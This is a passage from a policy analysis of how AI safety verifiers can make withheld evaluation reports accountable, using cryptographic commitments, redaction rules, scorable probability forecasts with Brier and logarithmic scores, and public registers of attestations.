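A verifier might also be tempted to rewrite a private report after it turns out to be wrong. A cryptographic commitment makes such a change detectable. It uses a hash function, a public formula that turns any file into a short code called a hash. SHA-256, a widely used hash function, always produces a 64-character hash. A file always produces the same hash, but changing a single comma produces a completely different one. Nobody knows a practical way to find two files with the same SHA-256 hash.

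Suppose a verifier finishes a hazardous report on Model X on March 1, 2027. It adds a long random string to the end of the file, calculates the file's hash, and publishes the hash that day in several archives that it can't edit. It keeps the report and the string secret until 2029, when the danger has passed, and then publishes both. Anyone can then recalculate the hash, and if it matches the one from 2027, the report hasn't changed since that hash was published.

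The random string matters most when the secret is short. If the verifier had published the hash of the word "yes" alone, a reader could hash "yes" and "no" and see which one matched. A longer statement can also be guessed if it has few possible versions. "Model X crossed the threshold in field G" has only eight versions if there are eight fields, and a score from 0.0% to 100.0% has 1,001. A computer could try them all in well under a second. Fixed headings are useful for other reasons, but they make reports easier to guess.

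A random string of 32 characters, each a digit or a letter from a to f, has about 3.4 × 10^38 possible values. Someone making a trillion guesses a second would need about 10^19 years to try them all, so the hash reveals nothing useful until the verifier publishes the string. If the string is lost, nobody can confirm the match, so the verifier must store it as carefully as the report.

A commitment proves that the report existed by a certain date and hasn't changed since. It doesn't prove that the report was true, because a verifier could invent a score, seal it and still pass the check.

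A verifier could also cheat by sealing two reports, one concluding that a model was dangerous and one that it was safe, and later opening whichever turned out to be right. To prevent this, it should publish exactly one numbered commitment for each model and promise to open them all, at least to a cleared panel. The panel could then confirm that a report still too dangerous to publish matches its hash.

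A verifier can also publish a separate hash for each section of a report, adding a different random string to each section before hashing it. After a few months, it could release the sections on dates, testers and access, along with their random strings, and keep the hazardous sections secret. Readers could then use the hashes to confirm that the verifier had not rewritten the released sections to suit later events. If every report has the same number of sections, attackers can't infer anything about the findings from the list of hashes.

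Anthropic could have used this method for the names it withheld. If an institution's work became public years later, Anthropic could open that name's commitment to show that it had identified the institution in 2026. It would have needed random strings for these commitments too, because otherwise someone could hash the name of every virology institute in the world and look for a match.

### Rules for redaction

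Readers of a redacted report see some of the evidence but can't tell how the rest would have changed their conclusions. So it matters who decides what to remove, and whether anyone has to disclose how important the removed material was.

METR has told readers in several reports whether redactions affected its conclusions. When asked about its evaluation of GPT-5, METR's Lucas Sato listed what it had redacted, including details of OpenAI's assurances to METR and some longer extracts from the model's reasoning. Sato added that none of the redactions had affected METR's conclusions or tone. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), a study of AI agents inside four companies, states at the top that no redacted information was important to its conclusions except where noted. SecureBio makes a similar promise in its principles.

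These statements don't limit what a developer can remove. When METR and Redwood Research investigated the incident at OpenAI in the summer of 2026, their agreement let OpenAI redact any nonpublic information except an agreed description of the investigation's scope and terms. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, has proposed a narrower rule for embedded assessments. A company could redact material that was sensitive for security or commercial reasons, legally privileged or confidential to someone else, but not a finding just because it was unfavorable. Charnock and colleagues would also have the evaluator keep editorial control and indicate whether each redaction matters to the conclusions.

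A developer could still call a great deal "commercially sensitive", since almost any bad result might drive customers away. If the developer and an evaluator disagree about a passage, they need someone to settle the matter, such as a cleared panel. Otherwise the evaluator can only tell readers that it objected.

The law requires less here. California's SB 53, which took effect in January 2026, requires developers to publish safety documents but lets them redact material to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security, or to comply with other laws. They must describe the character of each redaction and justify it, as far as those concerns allow, and keep the unredacted information for five years. The Illinois audit law has similar wording.

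The EU's voluntary code of practice relies more on the regulator. Companies that sign it give the European Commission's AI Office a full report on each of their most capable models, without redactions unless national security law requires them. They publish a summary only if that is necessary to assess or reduce serious risks, and they can leave out material that would weaken safeguards or reveal sensitive commercial information. The code also generally requires independent outside evaluators to test these models.

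| Rule or practice | Who decides what to remove | Who can see the full version | Must anyone disclose whether a redaction affects the conclusion? |
|---|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53 | Developer, for listed reasons | Developer, which must keep it for five years | No |
| EU code of practice | Developer, for listed reasons | AI Office | No |
| METR and Redwood Research at OpenAI | OpenAI, for almost any nonpublic information | OpenAI and the investigators | Not by law, but the investigators did |
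| Proposal by Charnock and colleagues | Developer, for narrow reasons; evaluator keeps editorial control | Developer and evaluator | Yes, the evaluator |

Ordinary readers learn more under California's approach, because a developer has to explain its redactions publicly. The European approach is better at catching a misleading summary early, since officials can compare it with the full report while people are still using the model. But unless those officials publish what they find, the public can't tell whether they made the comparison.

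## Making statements that can later be scored

Readers who can't see a verifier's evidence can still learn how far to trust its judgment if they can check how its earlier statements turned out. If a verifier writes only that Model X "poses no significant risk", almost nothing that happens later could show whether it was right. Verifiers can instead make statements that can be scored, each with a probability, a date and a test of whether it came true.

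### What makes a statement scorable

A good model is Metaculus' *Will an AI system be reported by OpenAI as of December 31st* (2024), a forecasting question on whether OpenAI would report, by the end of 2025, that an AI system had reached High or above for CBRN risk before safeguards. The question defines an event and a deadline, and OpenAI's own report would settle it without anyone having to publish hazardous information. Nine forecasters supplied the probability, which stood at 40% at one point.

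The answer was yes. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress?* describes a survey of 421 people whose median forecast on the same issue was 30%, and suggests that they underestimated how much models would help non-experts. But OpenAI first treated a model as High only as a precaution, so the answer shows what OpenAI decided and is only indirect evidence of what its models could do, as is often the case with events that are safe to announce.

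Definitions can also change before the deadline. When people answered the survey, OpenAI's definition of High included helping an expert develop a new kind of threat. OpenAI later moved that to Critical. It also dropped persuasion as a risk category, so nobody could settle the survey's question about it. A scorable statement should quote the definition it relies on and specify what happens if that definition changes.

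Small differences in wording can decide how a prediction is scored. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* reports a 2026 survey in which the median expert gave a 50% chance that the US, the UK or the EU would restrict an AI system's initial public release on safety grounds by 2030. Shortly after the survey closed in June, the US government suspended foreign nationals' access to two Anthropic models. This didn't count because the models had already been released, although many people would call it a restriction.

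### Turning one vague verdict into three scorable statements

Suppose a verifier tests Model X with its safeguards off in March 2027 and concludes that it gives novices "no meaningful uplift". The verifier could add three forecasts. (All details are invented.)

| Forecast | Probability | Deadline | Who settles it |
|---|---|---|---|
| In Institute Y's next novice trial, the success rate with Model X will be less than 5 percentage points above the rate with internet search alone | 80% | June 30, 2028 | Institute Y, by publishing both rates |
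| A second verifier, with the same version and at least 20 working days, will also place Model X below the capability threshold | 90% | September 30, 2027 | The second verifier, by publishing its verdict |
| An outside team, given 200 hours, will fail to get Model X to 60% on our private exam | 85% | December 31, 2027 | A government institute that holds the exam, by answering yes or no |

The trial is the closest to what readers care about, but chance affects its result. If each group has 100 people, each with a 10% chance of success, the AI group will lead by at least five percentage points about one time in seven, even if the model makes no difference. A verifier who was certain that Model X was useless should therefore put the probability that the AI group won't lead by that much at about 86%, not 100%.

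The second verifier could answer much sooner, though it might share the original verifier's blind spots. The outside team tests whether the verifier tried hard enough to bring out the model's ability. Each forecast also needs a rule for what happens if nobody runs the test, such as declaring it void.

The verifier doesn't name a task or a field in any of the three forecasts, so an attacker learns little except that the verifier is fairly confident in its verdict. The verifier should make the same three for every model, so that its choice of questions doesn't hint at what worried it.

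When the question itself is too hazardous to publish, the verifier could seal it with a cryptographic commitment, publish the probability and deadline, and let a panel with security clearance announce the answer. Similarly, by 2010 a US intelligence research agency had set up classified markets in which employees with top-secret access bet on clearly defined events, according to *Developing Decision-Making Expertise in Professional Sports Staff*, a paper on what sports teams can learn from forecasters.

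### The Brier and logarithmic scores

A scoring rule turns a probability and an outcome into a number. The two most popular, which *Proper scoring rules for estimation and forecast evaluation* (2025) traces to papers from 1950 and 1952, are

Brier score = (p − y)²

Logarithmic score = −ln(the probability given to what actually happened)

Here p is the published probability, and y is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't. Lower scores are better. A forecast of 90% earns a Brier score of 0.01 if the event happens and 0.81 if it doesn't. The corresponding logarithmic scores are 0.11 and 2.30. Some versions of the Brier score, including the one in *Calibration Scoring Rules for Practical Prediction Training* (2018), add the squared errors for "yes" and "no", which doubles every score.

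Both rules are strictly proper. *Theory and Applications of Proper Scoring Rules* (2014) defines this to mean that forecasters can expect their best score only by reporting what they really believe. For the Brier score, the proof is short. If a verifier believes that an event has probability q but publishes p, its expected score is

q(1 − p)² + (1 − q)p² = (p − q)² + q(1 − q).

Only the (p − q)² term depends on the published number, and it is smallest when p equals q. The table shows how a verifier who believes the probability is 70% would score. The last column uses the plain distance between forecast and outcome, which isn't a proper scoring rule, though it may seem fair.

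| Published probability | Expected Brier score | Expected logarithmic score | Expected distance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.25 | 0.69 | 0.50 |
| 70% | 0.21 | 0.61 | 0.42 |
| 90% | 0.25 | 0.76 | 0.34 |
| 100% | 0.30 | Infinite | 0.30 |

The verifier does best by publishing 70% under the Brier and logarithmic rules, but by claiming certainty under the distance rule.

Counting how often a verifier was right is a weaker rule. *Evaluating Probabilistic Classifiers* (2023) explains that such a count depends only on which side of 50% a forecast falls, so a verifier who exaggerates their confidence scores no worse than one who reports it honestly.

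Suppose two verifiers make forecasts about the same five events.

| Event | Verifier A | Verifier B | Did it happen? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 80% | 99% | Yes |
| 2 | 70% | 95% | Yes |
| 3 | 90% | 99% | Yes |
| 4 | 30% | 2% | No |
| 5 | 60% | 97% | No |
| Average Brier score | 0.12 | 0.19 | |
| Average logarithmic score | 0.39 | 0.72 | |

Each verifier was on the right side of 50% four times out of five, but B was nearly certain about the event it got wrong. Answering 50% every time would have given a Brier score of 0.25 and a logarithmic score of 0.69. B's Brier score is still better than that, but its logarithmic score is slightly worse, because the logarithmic rule penalizes confident mistakes more heavily. That heavier penalty seems appropriate for claims that a model is safe. But a single forecast of 0% for an event that then happens would make a verifier's average logarithmic score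 infinitely bad, permanently, so it makes sense to publish both scores.

Five events are far too few to conclude that A is better. If event 5 had happened, B's average Brier score would have been 0.001 and A's 0.08.

### How slowly a record builds

Suppose readers assume that a verifier's verdicts are right 95% of the time, and want to find out if the real figure is only 85%. They accept a 5% risk of wrongly concluding that a good verifier is the weaker kind, and want an 80% chance of catching a weaker one. If p₀ is 0.95 and p₁ is 0.85, the number of settled statements they need is roughly

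[(1.645 × √(p₀(1 − p₀)) + 0.84 × √(p₁(1 − p₁))) ÷ (p₀ − p₁)]²,

which is about 43. In practice, readers could lose confidence in a verifier that got five or more of the 43 wrong. A verifier that is right 95% of the time would do that badly about 6% of the time, and one that is right 85% of the time would do so about 79% of the time.

If readers instead doubt the verifier until it proves itself, they need about 59 statements. Telling 95% from 90% takes about 149.

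A short perfect record is weak evidence that a verifier is reliable. A verifier that is right 95% of the time has a 60% chance of getting ten statements in a row right, but one that is right 85% of the time still has a 20% chance.

A verifier that assessed six models a year and made three statements about each would need nearly two and a half years to make 43 statements. If its three statements about a model tended to be right or wrong together, it could need closer to seven years. By contrast, US intelligence agencies ran forecasting tournaments with hundreds of questions from 2011 to 2015 and judged the teams by their Brier scores (*Human and Algorithmic Predictions in Geopolitical Forecasting*).

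Once there are enough forecasts, readers can also check calibration: for example, whether events given a 20% chance happen about 20% of the time. In *Using prediction polling to harness collective intelligence for disease forecasting*, a crowd's forecasts about infectious diseases were typically off by about four percentage points on this measure. Good calibration is therefore possible in a related field, though those forecasters had many more questions to forecast than an AI verifier will.

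### Existing forecasts on AI and biological risk

In July 2025, the Forecasting Research Institute published a survey of 46 experts in biology and biosecurity and 22 top generalist forecasters. According to the institute's summary, *Forecasting biosecurity risks from large language models and the efficacy of safeguards*, participants estimated the chance of a human-caused epidemic with more than 100,000 deaths in 2028. They then re-estimated that chance under 13 scenarios in which AI had gained a particular ability.

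| Scenario | Median expert's estimate for the year |
|---|---|
| No conditions | 0.3% |
| AI matches a top team of virologists on the VCT | 1.5% |
| AI enables half of non-experts to complete a demanding virology task | 1.25% |
| The same, but with protection against attempts to get past AI safeguards, and mandatory screening of DNA orders and customers | 0.4% |

The question about the VCT, SecureBio's virology exam, resolved almost at once. Most participants expected AI to reach the level it specified after 2030. *Forecasting LLM-Enabled Biorisk and the Efficacy of Safeguards* reports that the researchers tested whether models already had this ability because the experts thought it would raise the risk so much. OpenAI's o3 had reached that level by April 2025, before the study came out. The institute thinks models have probably also met another condition, strong performance on long written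 questions about biological risk.

These questions were easy to settle safely because they concerned test scores. The estimates of epidemic risk are much harder to check, but readers can ask whether they are consistent. Once o3 had met the VCT condition, the experts' earlier estimates implied a risk of 1.5%. Yet when Parry and colleagues later surveyed 77 forecasters, before Active Site's laboratory trial reported its results, the median estimate for 2028 was again 0.3%. The participants were different, and the new question also counted outbreaks that caused $1 trillion in damage. Still, people may revise their estimates less when an ability arrives than they predicted they would.

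The same survey produced forecasts that the trial could settle directly.

| Median forecast of how many novices would complete all three core tasks | Internet only | With AI |
|---|---|---|
| Superforecasters | 8% | 16% |
| Virologists | 30% | 40% |
| All respondents | 12% | 27% |
| Actual result | 6.6% | 5.2% |

The virologists made the least accurate forecasts despite knowing the most about the work, but the differences between groups were not statistically significant. If the pattern holds, a verifier with excellent biologists might still need experienced forecasters to help quantify its conclusions.

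Of the 65 people who answered again after learning the results, 26 lowered their estimate of epidemic risk, 30 kept it and nine raised it. The median estimate fell from 0.3% to 0.2%. METR's *Five lessons from AI biology RCT* (2026) calls forecasts registered before a trial a very useful reference point because they show how surprising the result was.

The forecasters also predicted what would happen if someone repeated the trial with newer models. Their median forecast for the AI group's success rate was 7% in 2026 and 11% in 2030. For 2026, the middle half of the forecasts ranged from 6% to 7.5%. In an AI group of 77, like the original one, five successes is the only result within that range. A repeat of the same size could expose a large error, such as missing a jump to 25%, but it could hardly show which of the forecasters in that range was most accurate.

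Other published forecasts are hard to compare. In late 2025, the RAND Forecasting Initiative's *Forecasted Questions* listed a consensus probability of 7% that human bioengineering would cause a high-consequence biological event before 2030. That is about 1.7% a year, several times higher than 0.3%, but RAND also counts outbreaks among animals and plants.

### Attacks are too rare to score against

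The most important forecasts are the hardest to score. If the annual risk of a human-caused epidemic is 0.3%, the chance of ten years without one is 97%. If the risk is 1.5%, the chance is still 86%, so ten years without one would only slightly favor the lower estimate. The formula for comparing verifiers implies that it would take more than 250 years to tell the two estimates apart.

Scoring rules don't solve the problem of judging forecasts of rare events. *Decoding the Atmosphere*, a meteorology paper, reviews how Brier-type scores may be ill-suited to such events. In a year without an epidemic, a forecaster who said 0.3% would get a Brier score of 0.00001 and one who said 1.5% would get 0.0002. Both scores are close to a perfect 0, although the second forecaster put the risk five times higher.

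*A Pre-mortem on The First Major AI-Enabled Terrorism Event* (Casper, Kamachee and colleagues, 2026) offers nine falsifiable predictions about how the first major cyber, biological or chemical attack involving AI may happen. Such predictions can guide defenders now, but most presumably can't be scored until there is an attack. Verifiers should therefore build their track records on more frequent events, such as trial results and second opinions. A good record on these events is only indirect evidence that a verifier judges catastrophic risk well.

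### When a warning prevents what it predicted

If a developer reacts to a published forecast, there can be no number that a verifier could publish accurately. Suppose, using invented figures, that the verifier thinks there is a 40% chance that someone will get dangerous help from a model within a year, or 5% if the developer strengthens its safeguards. The developer will strengthen them only if the published forecast is 20% or higher. Any forecast below 20% would be too low, because the risk would stay at 40%. Any forecast of 20% or more would be too high, because the developer would act and the risk would fall to 5%.

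Its best expected Brier score comes from publishing exactly 20%, which matches neither of its beliefs. Oesterheld, Treutlein and colleagues (2023), in *Incentivizing honest performative predictions with proper scoring rules*, show more generally that when a forecast can influence the outcome, the report with the best expected score usually differs from what the forecaster believes. For yes-or-no questions, scoring rules can be designed to bring the report arbitrarily close to the belief if the forecast's influence is limited, but this is impossible for questions with more than two outcomes.

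Forecasters might also try to make their predictions come true. *Scoring Rules for Performative Binary Prediction* (Chan, 2022) shows that proper scoring rules can reward experts for manipulating events, and proposes simple rules that avoid this. For example, a verifier that had predicted the failure of a safeguard would improve its score by hinting at how to defeat it.

The verifier can avoid the dilemma by publishing both beliefs: 40% if the safeguards stay the same and 5% if the developer strengthens them. *Conditional Forecasts and Proper Scoring Rules for Reliable and Accurate Performative Predictions* (2025) examines forecasts of this kind. Such forecasts work best if publishing them affects the outcome only through the action named in the condition. But if the developer always strengthens the safeguards when warned, the 40% forecast can never be scored, and the verifier could exaggerate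 it without penalty.

It is better to score claims about a fixed version of the model. If a second verifier tests the version that caused the warning, new safeguards on the public version can't affect the result.

### Easy questions and changing models

A verifier could earn a nearly perfect score by predicting, with 99% confidence, that a series of weak models will stay below the threshold. Requiring the verifier to answer the same questions about every model prevents it from picking only the easy ones. Readers should also compare its score with that of a simple rule, such as always using the share of past models that stayed below the threshold as the predicted probability. If the verifier does no better than that rule, its secret evidence isn't improving its predictions much.

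In *Principal investigators over-optimistically forecast scientific and operational outcomes for clinical trials*, medical researchers gave their own trials an average 72% chance of closing on time, and 13% did. Their Brier score, where lower is better, was 0.52, compared with 0.25 for answering 50% every time and 0.14 for always using the base rate. Evaluators may well be just as optimistic about their own projects, so where possible they should forecast the results of other people's tests.

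Models and policies may change before a forecasting question is settled. In June 2025, Metaculus opened *When will Anthropic first report that an AI system reached or surpassed* (2025), which asks about "CBRN risk level 4". Three forecasters' combined estimate was October 2027. Anthropic now calls its thresholds CB-1 and CB-2, so someone may have to decide whether crossing CB-2 counts as reaching level 4.

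A verifier that makes its own forecasts should name the exact version of the model and ask the developer to preserve it. If the test becomes impossible, the forecast is void, but the verifier should still include it in its public count. Otherwise it could drop the forecasts that were going badly. Someone other than the verifier should decide which forecasts are void.

A result can be reinterpreted even after it is settled, as when Rodriguez and colleagues reanalyzed why novices had failed in Active Site's trial. Their reanalysis didn't change how many people completed the core tasks, so the earlier forecasts keep their scores. To avoid arguments, a forecast can specify that it will be scored on the first published figure unless the publisher corrects that figure by a set date.

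### Corrections, expiry dates and a public register

Verifiers also make mistakes unrelated to forecasting. METR, for example, estimates the length of task that an AI model can complete half the time. Its *Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results* (2026) discloses that, until early March, METR's calculation included a penalty term that was not part of the method it had described. The error tended to lower the estimates for weak models and raise them for strong ones. The correction is useful because METR dated it, gave the faulty formula and explained which way the results were off.

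SecureBio is right to include changes of opinion in its published corrections, because a verdict can become impossible to defend even when every number in the report is correct. The original statement and its score should stay visible beside the correction. Otherwise, a verifier could improve its record by rewriting statements that scored badly.

A correction can also miss some copies of an error. Epoch AI changed a computer-use score in its forecasting article from 66.3% to 72.6% and noted the edit, but the old figure remained in the appendix. Attestations spread through news reports and other companies' documents, so readers need one place to look up the current version.

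An expiry date addresses a different problem, a statement that was right but no longer applies. Active Site calls its trial a "snapshot" of novices' performance in mid-2025, warning readers not to apply it to later models, but doesn't say when to stop relying on it. The six-month limit that suits negative trial results could apply to every reassuring verdict. After that, a verdict would stop counting as current evidence until the verifier renewed it, but it wouldn't count as wrong.

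Forecasting sites such as Metaculus already keep public records of questions, dates and probabilities. A register of attestations could work much the same way, as these invented entries illustrate.

| Made | Statement | Probability | Deadline or expiry | Status |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| March 2027 | A second verifier will agree about Model X | 90% | September 2027 | Right; Brier score 0.01 |
| March 2027 | A novice trial will find a difference of less than 5 points with Model X | 80% | June 2028 | Void; the institute canceled the trial |
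| April 2027 | Model Z scored 47% on our private exam | Not a forecast | October 2027 | Corrected to 52% in May; verdict unchanged |
| May 2027 | Model W is below the threshold | 95% | November 2027 | Expired; never independently tested |

An independent body should run the register, because a verifier would be tempted to delete its worst entries. The register should include every verifier's statements in the same format and report how many are settled, void and still open. Readers need these counts because an excellent average score is not yet much reason to trust a verifier if only six of its statements have been settled and 40 were void.
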